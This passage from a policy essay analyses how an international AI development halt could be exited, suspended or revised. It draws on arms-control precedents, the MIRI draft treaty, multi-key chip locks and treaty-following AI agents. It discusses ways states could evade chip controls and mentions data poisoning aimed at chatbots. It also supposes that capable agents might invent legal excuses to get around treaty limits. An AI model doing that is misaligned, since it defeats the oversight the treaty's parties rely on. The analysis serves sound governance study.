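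These four withdrawals are weak evidence of how often a clause leads a government to stay, because a government that decides against leaving may never give notice. The Paris Agreement on climate change offers some evidence that delay can matter. Parties could not give notice of withdrawal in its first three years, and then had to give a year's notice. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost an election. His successor rejoined, and the country was outside the agreement for 107 days. The United States has since left again. A similar delay in a halt agreement could outlast a single government, but four years is a long time in AI development.

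### What counts of exits can show

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. Of 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, 191 (3.5 percent) had lost at least one member. Among treaties from the first five years after the war, the share was 14 percent.

On this evidence, withdrawal is uncommon but not extremely rare. But the figures are a poor guide to how long a halt would last. They exclude treaties between two states, so the ABM withdrawal does not appear in them. They also leave out threats to withdraw and notices that states cancelled before they took effect. A state that replaces an old labour convention with a newer one counts the same as a state that leaves a security treaty, and the databases rarely record why anyone left. For most of the treaties, leaving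 also offered nothing comparable to the gains from winning an AI race, so the temptation to leave was probably much weaker.

Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied 86 agreements in *Exit, No Exit*. According to Finke, a withdrawal notice period of four months falls at the 28th percentile of their data, so more than two-thirds of the agreements required longer notice. The NPT and New START require three months, which is short by this standard even though both treaties concern nuclear weapons. These figures cover only the terms negotiators wrote, so they don't show whether departing states kept to the notice period or whether a longer one would have changed their minds.

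Leaving can also damage a state's relations with the other members. Schmidt argues in *Damaged Relations* that those members later ratify fewer agreements with the state that left. The prospect of this would probably discourage a government from leaving for a small advantage. But a government that expected superintelligence to give it a decisive lead might not care much about future treaties.

### Suspension, reinterpretation and expiry

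A state may be able to stop performing its obligations while remaining a party. On 21 February 2023, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START, which limited Russian and American long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but had no clause on suspension. Finke notes that Russia accused the United States of non-compliance. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and later withheld some of its own data in response.

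Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits, but it stopped exchanging data and refused inspections. The same move would be especially harmful to an AI halt. A country could promise to observe the limit on training runs while shutting inspectors out of its data centres, and its rival would have to take the promise on trust. Missile silos are visible from space, but a satellite that finds a large data centre cannot see what the chips inside are computing.

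Suspension is hard to abolish because it also protects honest parties. The Vienna Convention lets a state suspend or end a two-party treaty after a material breach by the other side. Without such a right, a country that caught its rival racing would have to keep restraining itself. But a country that is cheating can make the same accusation as its victim. A halt agreement could at least require independent inspectors to examine the claim before anyone suspended the limits, and keep inspections running in the meantime.

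A government can also change its obligations by reinterpreting an agreement. Article V of the ABM Treaty banned both sides from developing, testing or deploying space-based missile defences. For thirteen years the United States had treated the ban as covering every kind of technology. In October 1985 the Reagan administration, which was pursuing a space-based defence programme, announced a more permissive reading. It argued that a statement attached to the treaty allowed the parties to develop and test systems based on new physical principles, such as lasers, and restricted only their deployment.

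The two sides had amended the treaty by a joint protocol in 1974, but this time the United States did not seek Soviet consent. It also gave no notice of withdrawal, because it claimed to be staying in the treaty. Secretary of State George Shultz soon said that the broad reading was legally justified but that the programme would keep to the narrow one for the time being. Congress then refused to fund tests that only the broad reading would have allowed, and the Clinton administration dropped that reading in 1993. The resistance that mattered came from Congress, which controlled the money, and a government with no independent legislature would not face that obstacle.

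A halt that counts training operations would be open to similar arguments. A country might claim that the computing a model uses to invent and solve its own practice problems is not training. Under the MIRI draft, disputes go to the Executive Council, where a founding state can block a ruling against its interpretation. Detailed definitions would help, as would a rule that an activity remains forbidden while the parties disagree about it.

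A sunset clause creates a different kind of unilateral right, because any party can end the halt by declining to renew it, without giving a reason or breaking a promise. Koremenos found that the typical agreement in her sample has a limited duration, as do more than 80 percent of the economic agreements. The expiry date is at least public, so neither side can surprise the other with it, although both may stockpile chips as it approaches.

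New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, ran for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five, which the two governments used in 2021. Its terms allowed no further extension, so keeping binding limits after it expired on 5 February 2026 required a new treaty, which either government could prevent just by not signing.

The NPT's negotiators prevented any single state from ending the treaty by refusing to renew it. They gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years and let a majority of the parties decide how long it would continue after that. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. This would not work for a halt with two members, because a majority would require both, and either could still end the halt by refusing to renew. The two members could instead let the halt continue by default and require both signatures to end it.

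### Promises that one company can rewrite

The leading AI companies publish safety policies describing the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Some of these policies include a promise to stop under certain conditions, which resembles a small halt agreement, except that each company makes the promise by itself and can change it without anyone else's consent.

Anthropic needed no rival's consent when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. The third version dropped that unconditional commitment and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company reasoned that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world might end up less safe.

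The reasoning may well be sincere, and it closely follows the logic of the race. OpenAI had already said in its revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025 that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a provision makes the competitive pressure explicit, but it also allows the least cautious company to lead the others to loosen their policies.

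California now requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and to explain any material change within 30 days. A developer can still revise its framework without anyone else's consent, but it must disclose the change. A rival deciding whether to slow down would learn of the change only after the company had made it, which is weaker protection than the three months' notice of withdrawal that New START requires.

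### Article XV of the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft keeps the usual right to withdraw but removes most of its practical use. Article XV allows withdrawal on the same ground as the ABM Treaty, extraordinary events, but does not require a country to state what those events were. During the 12-month notice period, the country must help the others confirm that it will be unable to develop or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves.

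Scher and colleagues would require a withdrawing country to surrender or disable its advanced chip-making equipment and large chip clusters. They acknowledge that these duties go beyond anything they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. Miotti's draft has no similar duties, so a country could leave after six months with all its chips.

A country that withdraws remains exposed to what the draft calls protective actions. If there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence, the remaining parties may sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Outside emergencies, they must first try measures such as sanctions. Article XV therefore lets a state leave the agreement without freeing it to resume the race. The state also loses its say in the agreement's decisions and the right to use large AI clusters even for permitted work,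 while the remaining parties can keep theirs running.

As intended, no calculating government would use this right to gain an advantage, but the right also fails to provide much of the insurance that states want. If an outsider were catching up, leaving would only weaken the country. If the other founding state had cheated, the victim would have to hand over its chips to leave, supervised by a Council on which the cheat still sat. The victim would do better to invoke the other side's breach and suspend the treaty, so the strict exit clause could push states towards a less orderly way out. The draft needs a separate rule for victims of proven cheating that lets them defend themselves without first giving up their chips.

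Whether a state would sign probably depends on what its leaders believe about superintelligence. A government that expects any race to end in human extinction loses little by giving up the right to join one, and gains a great deal if its rival does the same. But a government that puts the danger at a few percent would see signing as permanently giving up a strategic technology. The nuclear powers feared nuclear war and still kept the right to leave their treaties on three or six months' notice, with their arsenals intact. Washington and Beijing are therefore unlikely to both accept Article XV unless they come to fear AI much more than either has shown.

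It is also doubtful that a state would obey after leaving. Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for pursuing a state after it has left a treaty, but they concede that the sanctions did not stop its weapons programme. Those sanctions also needed the approval of the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto and would not vote to punish themselves. The other precedents in the draft's commentary include sabotage and air strikes against Iran and the bombing of Iraq, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Attacking American or Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war, so a threat to do so may not be believable.

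The legal basis for using force is also uncertain. A treaty can impose duties that continue after a member leaves, but the UN Charter prevails over other treaties and generally forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The draft relies on self-defence, but many governments, including the one being attacked, would deny that a training run amounts to an armed attack.

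A more immediate problem is that Article XV requires a departing country to surrender its clusters during the 12 months but sets no earlier deadline, so the country could keep them until the final weeks. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the draft's training limit, but a data centre with 100,000 of them could reach it in less than three hours. In a year it could perform about 3,000 times the permitted number of operations. The country would first have to expel or deceive the inspectors, but it would already have announced that it was leaving.

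The agreement could require a departing country to shut down its large clusters within days of giving notice and spend the rest of the year on inspections and removal. This would close the gap for a country that followed the rules, but a country that meant to race would skip the notice. The other parties could then stop it only if they already had some physical control over its chips.

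## How joint revision is written into treaties and machines

Article XV of the MIRI draft makes the consequences of unilateral withdrawal so severe that a government unhappy with the training limit would probably try to change the limit from within the agreement. It would then depend on the joint revision rules, which determine whose consent a change needs, whether silence counts as consent, and which limit applies while the parties disagree.

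### A higher limit under the MIRI draft

Suppose the United States wants to raise the draft's limit on training runs from 10^24 operations to 10^25. The higher limit would allow training runs the size of those for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues estimate at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations. It would still rule out a run the size of GPT-4's, which MIRI lists as the first model estimated to have passed 10^25.

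Article IV lets the treaty's technical body change the training thresholds without an amendment, through a process set out in Article III. The body can test the models that countries are still allowed to train and so learn how capable a given amount of computing now makes them. Its head, the Director-General, then proposes a new threshold, which either founding state can veto through its seat on the Executive Council.

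The draft is unclear about what happens if one of the two states doesn't respond to a proposed change. Article XIV says the technical body "may change" definitions subject to a veto, which suggests that a new limit stands unless a state objects. Article III gives the Director-General only the power to propose changes, which suggests that the Council must approve them first. If China didn't respond to a proposal to raise the limit, the limit would rise under the first reading but not the second. The draft also sets no deadline for a veto, so a state could veto a new limit months after companies had begun to plan around it.

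Changing the purpose of an article or the structure of the Council requires an amendment. The Council must send every party the proposal and explain its reasons and expected effects, but the amendment takes effect as soon as the Council's own members agree. Other parties can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement is most flexible if few parties must consent to changes, though this leaves most of the world without a vote.

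Even with a limit of 10^25, an American company would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for any run above 10^22 operations, and the draft does not require inspectors to give a reason for refusing. The higher limit would only let the company apply for permission to do a larger run. Either founding state can therefore tighten the halt by itself. If China's inspectors refused every application, the effective limit would fall to 10^22 for every party, except where the technical body had already approved an exemption, such as one for medical AI. China's main reason not to do this is that the United States could do the same.

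### Emergency changes

The Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of chip cluster that countries must declare, and the boundaries of banned research if waiting would pose a security risk. After 30 days, the change needs the Council's approval, which either founding state can refuse.

Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that makes models dangerous at 10^23 operations. The Director-General lowers the limit to 10^23 the same day. A month later, the United States wants to keep the lower limit but China does not. The limit therefore reverts to the old 10^24, even though the new training method has made that limit too loose.

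Scher and colleagues worry that overzealous officials might impose pointless restrictions, and the 30-day lapse guards against this. The lapse also does limited harm for training runs, because American inspectors could keep refusing any run above 10^23. But inspectors have no similar veto over what the other two emergency powers cover. If the danger came from a published algorithm that anyone could run on a small cluster, one founding state could let the research ban lapse and the other couldn't keep it in force. The draft would be safer if an emergency restriction on research lasted until an independent panel had examined the evidence.

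The wording also leaves open whether the emergency power can loosen a limit. A Director-General might argue during a cyberattack that failing to train a better defensive model was itself a security risk. A few added words restricting the power to tightening limits would remove the doubt.

### The September 2025 text

An earlier version of the treaty appeared in September 2025, alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and gave many more states a say. Its Article III set up a 15-member council and a conference in which every party had one vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat on the council, and the conference would elect the other ten members.

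Under Article XIV of that version, any party could propose an amendment. One third of the parties had to support considering it, and it took effect only if every party accepted it and none voted against it. If the council recommended the proposal, however, it would count as approved unless a party rejected it within 90 days, which is known as a silence procedure.

The training limit was much easier to change than the rest of the treaty. The September version of *Article IV* let the agency's staff change the limit if a majority of the council approved. Eight of the 15 members could therefore have raised it to 10^25 even if the United States and China both voted against it. Neither country seems likely to accept that.

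The November draft removed this weakness by giving each founding state a veto, which protects better against a reckless loosening but makes a necessary tightening harder to keep. In both drafts, an emergency change lapses after 30 days without approval. Under the September version, however, the council had only 24 hours to look for consensus before deciding by majority vote, so no single state could force a return to a limit that most of the council thought dangerous.

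### How the Chemical Weapons Convention changes

Scher and colleagues borrowed several provisions from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 parties. *Article XV* of the convention sets out two ways to change its text. One is amendment, which needs the support of one third of the parties (65 states) before they will meet to consider it. At the meeting, a majority of all the parties (97 states) must vote in favour and none may vote against. Once every state that voted in favour has ratified the amendment, it binds all the parties, including those that abstained or stayed away. A state that opposes an amendment must therefore attend and vote against it, whereas under the Vienna Convention's default rule an amendment binds only the states that accept it.

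Technical changes to the annexes, such as the lists of controlled chemicals, follow a silence procedure. The director-general of the organisation that runs the convention must assess a proposal within 60 days of receiving it. Meanwhile, the organisation's executive council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to make a recommendation. If the council recommends the change, it passes unless a party objects within another 90 days. It normally takes effect 180 days after the parties receive notice of the approval. The whole process takes about 12 months if every stage runs to its limit.

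An objection sends the proposal to the next conference of the parties, which can adopt it by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus, so one government can delay a change but not block it. The September treaty text applied the silence procedure to amendments of the articles themselves and provided no such vote, so a single rejection would have prevented an amendment from passing by that procedure.

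The convention also bars parties from using the easier amendment procedure to change some technical rules, including those for challenge inspections, in which one state demands a search of a suspected site in another. A halt agreement could do the same. Its parties might accept quick updates to the list of controlled chips, but they would be unwise to let anyone weaken the inspections as quickly.

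The silence procedure has been slow. The parties first changed the lists of chemicals after the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding such agents in October 2018, and the addition took effect 20 months later, in June 2020. If the computing power needed for a given AI capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of about six in that time.

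States can also change how a treaty works without amending its text. In June 2018 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention gave the OPCW the power to name those responsible for chemical attacks. Before that, it could only establish whether an attack had happened. *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote* (2018) reports that the British proposal needed a two-thirds majority and passed by 82 votes to 24, despite Syria's opposition and obstruction by Russia and Iran. A single vote against would have defeated it if it had been an amendment. A halt agreement should therefore say which decisions count as amendments, because a party that cannot get a change through one procedure will try another.

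### Ozone adjustments and missile defence sites

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets a majority bind the minority on some changes. Controlling a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. But the parties can tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already controls by passing an "adjustment", which binds every party, including any that voted against it.

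The parties must first try to reach consensus on an adjustment. If they fail, the adjustment needs the votes of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Under the original 1987 rule, the two-thirds instead had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice.

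The procedure has worked quickly enough to keep up with the science. The original treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete phase-out, first by 2000 and then by 1996. But the parties reached these decisions by consensus, so nobody knows whether a major producer would have obeyed an adjustment it had voted against. An outvoted country could also leave on a year's notice.

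A halt agreement could weight votes by computing power, as the 1987 rule weighted them by consumption. But if one country held more than half of the world's AI chips, that formula would give it a veto. If a rule required the consent of both the United States and China, any question that divided them would again need consensus between the two.

The United States and the Soviet Union tightened the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by mutual agreement. The 1972 treaty let each side defend two sites, its capital and one field of missile silos. In July 1974 they signed a protocol that limited each side to one site, and it took effect in May 1976. Neither country had built a second site, so neither had to dismantle anything.

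The protocol is weak evidence that rivals can agree on painful changes, because both sides gave up only an option they were not using. But it did make their existing restraint more binding, since neither country could any longer start a second site without the other's consent. AI companies or states that are already holding back for their own reasons could likewise use joint revision to turn a temporary choice into a commitment.

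### An asymmetric rule

None of these treaties lets one party impose a stricter limit on everyone. Under an asymmetric rule, any one party acting alone could tighten the limit for everyone or halt development, but loosening the limit would require every party's consent.

The argument for the rule is that the parties can later lift a needless restriction, but may not get a chance to tighten a limit that was too loose.

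Suppose there are five parties, and each has a 60 percent chance of recognising a real danger and a 10 percent chance of seeing one that does not exist. If their judgements are independent, there is a 99 percent chance (1 − 0.4^5) that at least one recognises a real danger, but only a 68 percent chance that a majority does. The chance of a false alarm is 41 percent if one party is enough to raise it, and less than 1 percent if it takes a majority. If one suspected danger in ten is real, the asymmetric rule does better than majority voting as long as missing a danger is at least 12 times as bad as a false alarm. Missing a danger that might end in human extinction would be far more than 12 times as bad.

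In practice, governments that read the same intelligence reports and listen to the same scientists will tend to miss the same dangers, so the benefit would be smaller than this. The calculation also assumes that the parties are honest, but a country with few AI chips might ask for a very low limit only because it would lose little. Honest disagreement can cause problems too. Suppose three countries would ideally set the limit at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations. A majority would support 10^24 over either alternative, but under the asymmetric rule the limit would fall to 10^23 and stay there until the most cautious country changed its mind. The rule therefore suits parties with similar stakes, such as two leading AI powers, better than a treaty open to every country.

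An agreement that allows tightening without everyone's consent needs a clear definition of tightening. If the parties replaced a limit on computing power with a test of dangerous capabilities, some large models would become legal and some small ones illegal. A cautious definition would count a change as tightening only if everything it permits was already permitted. Any other change would need everyone's consent, even if it made the halt stricter overall.

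The parties could reduce abuse by requiring any state that tightens the limit to publish its evidence, and by letting the stricter limit lapse after a fixed period unless the other parties confirm it. The lapse would recreate the problem with the MIRI draft's emergency changes, so the period should at least be long enough for a serious investigation. For a new training method, that might be six months instead of 30 days.

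### One proposal under four rules

A hypothetical halt agreement has nine parties and a limit of 10^24 operations. The table shows what would happen to a proposal to raise the limit to 10^25, and to one party's wish to cut it to 10^23.

| Rule | Eight approve the increase and one does not answer | Eight approve the increase and one refuses | One wants a cut and eight oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
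| Unanimity | Stays at 10^24 | Stays at 10^24 | Stays at 10^24 |
| Majority | Rises to 10^25 | Rises to 10^25 | Stays at 10^24 |
| Silence for 90 days | Rises to 10^25 | Stays at 10^24 | Stays at 10^24 |
| Asymmetric | Stays at 10^24 | Stays at 10^24 | Falls to 10^23 |

Unanimity and the silence procedure differ only when a party fails to answer, which the silence procedure treats as consent. A government with few AI specialists could easily miss a technical proposal among dozens of others, so silence procedures favour the states that write the proposals. A halt agreement could use the silence procedure for tightening the limit and require written consent from every party for loosening it, so that states could not relax the limit just because one government had missed a proposal.

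In an agreement between only the United States and China, majority voting and unanimity are the same, so much of the argument over voting rules would start only when a third state received a vote. How the agreement treats silence and whether its revision rule is symmetric or asymmetric would matter from the start.

### Locks that need every party's key

Legal rules on revision depend on states obeying them, and a country planning to race might ignore the treaty's procedures altogether. A lock on the chips themselves could help by making some forbidden changes physically difficult.

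Nuclear weapons provide an old precedent. From 1959 to 1963, American Thor missiles stood at British air bases under a dual-key arrangement, so neither government could use them without the other. A British officer held the key that started the launch, and an American officer held the key that armed the warhead.

A modern lock would use digital signatures. Each party has a secret key for signing messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check that a signature is genuine. The manufacturer would build the parties' public keys into every AI chip. To use a group of chips, their owner would need a permit stating which chips may run and for how long. The chips would work only if the permit carried enough valid signatures.

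Engineers call this a k-of-n scheme, where *n* is the number of keys and *k* is the number of signatures needed. Any *k* parties can issue a permit, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can prevent one by refusing to sign. With two countries and a 2-of-2 lock, each can block the other. If they gave a third key to an international agency and used a 2-of-3 lock, either country could run its chips with the agency's signature, even if the other refused. With nine parties, a 9-of-9 lock requires unanimity and a 5-of-9 lock requires a majority.

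The signatures are ordinary technology. Holders of cryptocurrency use such schemes to protect shared accounts, and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, can use its master key only if at least three of seven designated officers at a site take part. But no existing AI chip can reliably enforce such a lock while in a building controlled by a government that wants to break it. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that it would take two to five years to develop controls that could withstand a capable state trying to cheat in secret. They think adding the controls to existing chips could then take another one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Their draft therefore begins with inspectors in declared facilities and treats controls on the chips as a later improvement.

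Anyone who can update the chips' internal software could also rewrite the lock. American companies design most AI chips, so China would have good reason to fear that the US government could order an update that removes the need for a Chinese signature. The parties would have to apply the same signature rule to software updates as to permits. Otherwise one side could still make revisions unilaterally, even though the treaty required them to be joint.

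### When a key is missing

A party may fail to sign because it objects, wants to be paid, or has a government in chaos. Whatever the reason, the designers must decide in advance whether the chips run or stop without its signature.

| Rule built into the chips | If one party withholds its signature | Who has the stronger position |
|---|---|---|
| They run only while all parties keep renewing a permit | They stop when the permit expires | The party that wants less development |
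| They run until all parties sign an order to stop | They keep running | The party that wants more development |
| They run until any one party signs an order to stop | They keep running unless another party signs | The party that wants less, if its order gets through |

The first two designs both require everyone's consent, but they favor opposite sides. An expiring permit is a sunset clause in reverse, because when it expires, the chips stop and their owner needs the others' agreement to use them again.

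The third design resembles the asymmetric rule, but a country that wanted to race could disconnect its data centres so that the order to stop never arrived. Expiring permits solve this because the chips stop when the permit runs out, without receiving any message. The chips must have a clock or counter that the owner cannot turn back.

An expiry date is also a crude way to enforce a training limit. At full speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about 28 hours, so a 30-day permit would allow roughly 26 times that limit. The permit could instead allow a fixed number of operations. But chips also perform operations when they run existing models, which the draft allows, and a simple count would not show whether the chips had spent a month on an illegal training run or on answering customers' questions. The parties would still need inspectors or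 a technical way to check what the chips compute.

The more strictly the chips enforce the lock, the more damage a missing key can do. Hospitals, banks and power companies may depend on AI services that run on the same hardware. If every permit had to be renewed each week, a quarrel about trade could shut those services down, and each party would gain a powerful threat against the others. The parties could give approved services long permits on chips with slow interconnections, which are poorly suited to large training runs, and keep short permits for clusters that could be used to race. They would have to decide which clusters belong in each group and agree on a separate rule for revising that decision.

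### AI agents that follow a treaty

A lock on chips controls whether they run, but not what people or AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) do with them. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building treaty limits into the agents. A treaty-following agent would carry out its government's instructions unless they would breach a designated treaty. If agents did much of a country's AI research, a treaty could slow that research because the agents would refuse to do the forbidden parts.

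Suppose an official asks an agent to organise 20 training runs, each just below the limit, and then merge the results into one model. The agent would search the treaty for relevant terms and find the definition of a training run. It would consider whether the 20 runs count as one, consult any relevant rulings and estimate the chance that the plan breaches the treaty. If that chance were higher than the treaty allows, the agent would refuse and perhaps suggest a lawful alternative.

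The parties would keep their joint revision right, because they could amend the treaty and the agents would then follow the new text. If only some parties accepted an amendment, each agent would need to know which version bound its own government. Agents would also need to keep up with later agreements about the treaty's meaning, since the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to take these into account along with the parties' practice in applying the treaty.

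This creates a new way to change an agreement without anyone else's consent. If agents learn from the internet how states apply a treaty, a government could flood the internet with false accounts of that practice. *Treaty-Following AI* cites a pro-Russian network that published as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence chatbots, and tests in which leading chatbots repeated its false stories at least a third of the time. The article suggests that agents could rely only on authenticated records. It would make sense to require every party to sign those records, as with the chip permits, so that no one could add a new interpretation alone.

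Someone must also settle what the treaty means when its text is unclear. Otherwise, each government's agents might interpret it in that government's favor, and two agents could follow the same treaty differently. The parties could create a tribunal whose rulings all the agents must follow. It could even decide hypothetical cases in advance, such as the 20 merged runs. But the tribunal could gradually move away from what the parties intended, until one of them leaves. An asymmetric rule might help here as well. A ruling that narrowed what agents may do would apply at once, while one that widened it would need every party's approval first.

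No state has yet adopted such an arrangement, though part of the technology exists. AI companies already train models to follow written documents, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. But each company can rewrite its own document, so the revision right is unilateral. A treaty-following agent would need a text that no single government or company could change.

*Treaty-Following AI* judged the agents of its time too brittle and unreliable for the job. It cited an experiment in which AI-written arguments were entered in a leading international law competition for students in 2025. Their scores ranged from average to superior, although the judges found the legal analysis weak. Better models may well overcome that weakness. Verification is harder, because each government would have to confirm that its rival was still running the approved agents. The article suggests comparing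 the agents' parameters with an approved copy, or making the agents connect regularly to a certified server that audits their legal judgements. Every new generation of agents would need the same checks, and more capable agents might also be better at inventing legal excuses that human lawyers could not fault.

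## When the parties agree to a change that harms others

A rule that requires every party's consent, whether given on paper or through keys to the chips, protects the parties from one another but does not protect anyone else. Two rivals that no longer fear each other may both expect to gain from reopening the race, and the joint revision right then lets them do so lawfully. A change that benefits every party but harms people outside the agreement is a collusive revision, even if the parties act openly and wish no one harm.

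### What the parties leave out

Suppose two parties are considering reopening the race, and each would gain 2 units by doing so. Reopening also adds a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would do 100 units of harm to the world. Each party would suffer a tenth of that harm, so its expected loss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1 unit.

| | Gain from reopening | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| First party | 2 | 1 | +1 |
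| Second party | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Everyone else | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| World | 4 | 10 | −6 |

Both parties consent, although the world as a whole loses 6. Neither has cheated or misjudged the danger. Four-fifths of the expected loss falls on other people, and the parties leave that share out of their decision.

In general, a party consents if

*g* > *p* × *s* × *L*,

where *g* is its private gain, *p* the added probability of disaster, *s* the party's own share of the loss and *L* the total loss. With the numbers above, each party accepts any probability below 20 percent. The world gains 4 and risks 100, so it is worse off once the probability passes 4 percent. Anywhere between 4 and 20 percent, the joint revision right brings the race back at the world's expense. The penalties for racing alone never apply, because nobody has broken a promise, and the inspectors who used to block large training runs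 now approve them.

The table assumes that outsiders gain nothing from reopening. If new medicines and cheaper services were worth more than 8 to them, reopening would leave them better off, so a rule that blocked every loosening would sometimes hurt the people it was meant to protect.

In principle, outsiders could also pay the parties to keep the halt. Paying each party slightly more than 1 would be enough, and outsiders stand to lose 8. But billions of people would each prefer that somebody else paid, and the payments would reward the parties for proposing dangerous changes.

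Wider membership works better. If ten parties covered the whole world, each gaining 2 and bearing a tenth of the loss, each would break even at 20 percent, the same point as the world. They would therefore refuse every change that harmed the world overall. But the agreement would have ten vetoes instead of two, and a government that signs for its people may not share their interests.

### If the disaster would kill the parties too

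Someone who trusts the joint revision right can reply that the parties to a halt have interests much closer to the public's than an ordinary cartel has. Members of a cement cartel do not suffer much from expensive cement, but human extinction would kill the leaders, shareholders and citizens of every party to a halt.

To test this reply, suppose the disaster were a hundred times worse. Each party would now lose 1,000 if the disaster happened and would refuse to reopen the race unless the probability were below 0.2 percent, so it would reject a 10 percent chance. The world would break even at 0.04 percent. Collusive revision is still possible between 0.04 and 0.2 percent, but that range is far narrower than before.

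The upper figure is still five times the lower one, because the two parties together bear only a fifth of the loss. That fraction is roughly right for the United States and China, which have about a fifth of the world's population. Two governments that counted only their own citizens would leave out nearly four deaths in five. But leaders could also lose their own lives, and this may well matter more to them than any share of a global total.

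The reply is a good reason to expect parties to refuse a reopening they believed likely to end in extinction. It is a weaker reason if they underestimate the danger, and people who expect to profit from AI have a motive to believe low estimates. The gains may also grow with the stakes. If each party expected to gain 200 instead of 2, the range would return to 4 to 20 percent.

The reply is weak for harms short of extinction. A government could survive mass unemployment abroad or cyberattacks on countries with weaker defences, and it might benefit from better tools for watching its own critics.

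### Three changes that rivals could agree on

The simplest way for the parties to collude is to raise the limit together. If the United States and China both moved from 10^24 operations to 10^26, neither would fall behind the other, so neither would have the usual reason to refuse. Countries without large data centres would face the same new dangers and probably receive less of the profit.

The parties could also exempt their armed forces or intelligence services. Governments often want such exceptions. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, for example, excludes national defence and does not require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Two rivals might struggle to agree on a military exemption, since each would be the other's most likely target. A surveillance exemption would be easier to agree on, because each government would mainly use the resulting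 systems on people within its own borders.

A third possibility is a rule that keeps newcomers out. The parties might decide that only organisations already running approved data centres may apply for large training runs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty drew a similar line when it recognised as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a device before 1967, but most of the states it excluded from that status chose to join the treaty. If the parties to a two-party AI agreement used their control of chips to enforce a cut-off date, it would bind countries and companies that had never accepted it.

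A ban on newcomers might make disaster less likely, because fewer organisations would be doing dangerous work, but it would also leave everyone else dependent on a few suppliers with no new competitors. An asymmetric revision rule, under which any one party may tighten the halt, would not prevent such a ban, which counts as tightening because it permits nothing that was previously forbidden.

### The naval agreement of 1935

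In 1935, Britain and Germany agreed between themselves to loosen a multilateral arms limit. The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany, limited the German navy to six old battleships, six light cruisers and two dozen smaller vessels, and banned submarines. Britain, France and Italy were all parties to the treaty, and in April 1935 they met at Stresa and jointly criticised Germany's rearmament.

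Two months later, on 18 June, Britain signed the Anglo-German Naval Agreement. It let Germany build a fleet with up to 35 percent of the British fleet's tonnage, close to the share the Washington Naval Treaty had given France in battleships. Germany could have 45 percent of Britain's submarine tonnage and, in some circumstances, as much as Britain. Britain told France about the plan in advance but signed without French consent.

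British officials reasoned that Germany would build ships anyway and that a ceiling of 35 percent was better than none. They had a point, since Germany commissioned its first new submarine eleven days after the signing and must have been building it while the ban still applied. Without the agreement, Germany would probably have built a fleet with no limit rather than keep to the one Versailles allowed. But France also faced the larger German navy, and Britain had given up a limit that protected France as well as itself.

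Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939. When war began that September, Germany still had fewer large surface ships than the agreement allowed, but it also had 57 submarines, which later attacked the shipping of many countries, including Britain's. Germany might have built the submarines without the agreement, but the agreement removed the legal objection to them.

Article 41 of the Vienna Convention now restricts bargains of this kind. Some of the parties to a treaty may modify it among themselves if the treaty allows this. If the treaty neither allows nor prohibits the change, they may still make it, provided that the change leaves the other parties' rights and obligations intact and does not concern a term essential to the treaty's purpose. Normally they must notify the other parties first. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Convention, cited changes to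 the substantive terms of a disarmament treaty as an example of what Article 41 would forbid. The Convention does not apply to earlier treaties, but Britain's bargain would clearly have failed the Article 41 test.

In an AI halt with twelve members, Article 41 would stop two of them from privately releasing each other from the training limit. It would not protect outsiders if all twelve agreed to release one another, and a halt between two states has no other parties to protect. It would also do little for the ordinary members of the MIRI treaty, because the draft lets the states on the Executive Council amend the text for everyone.

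### When slowing down is the alleged collusion

The companies whose leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026 face the opposite accusation, that slowing down together would harm outsiders. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals that agree to improve their products more slowly could save money on research while their customers pay the same price for worse products than they would otherwise get.

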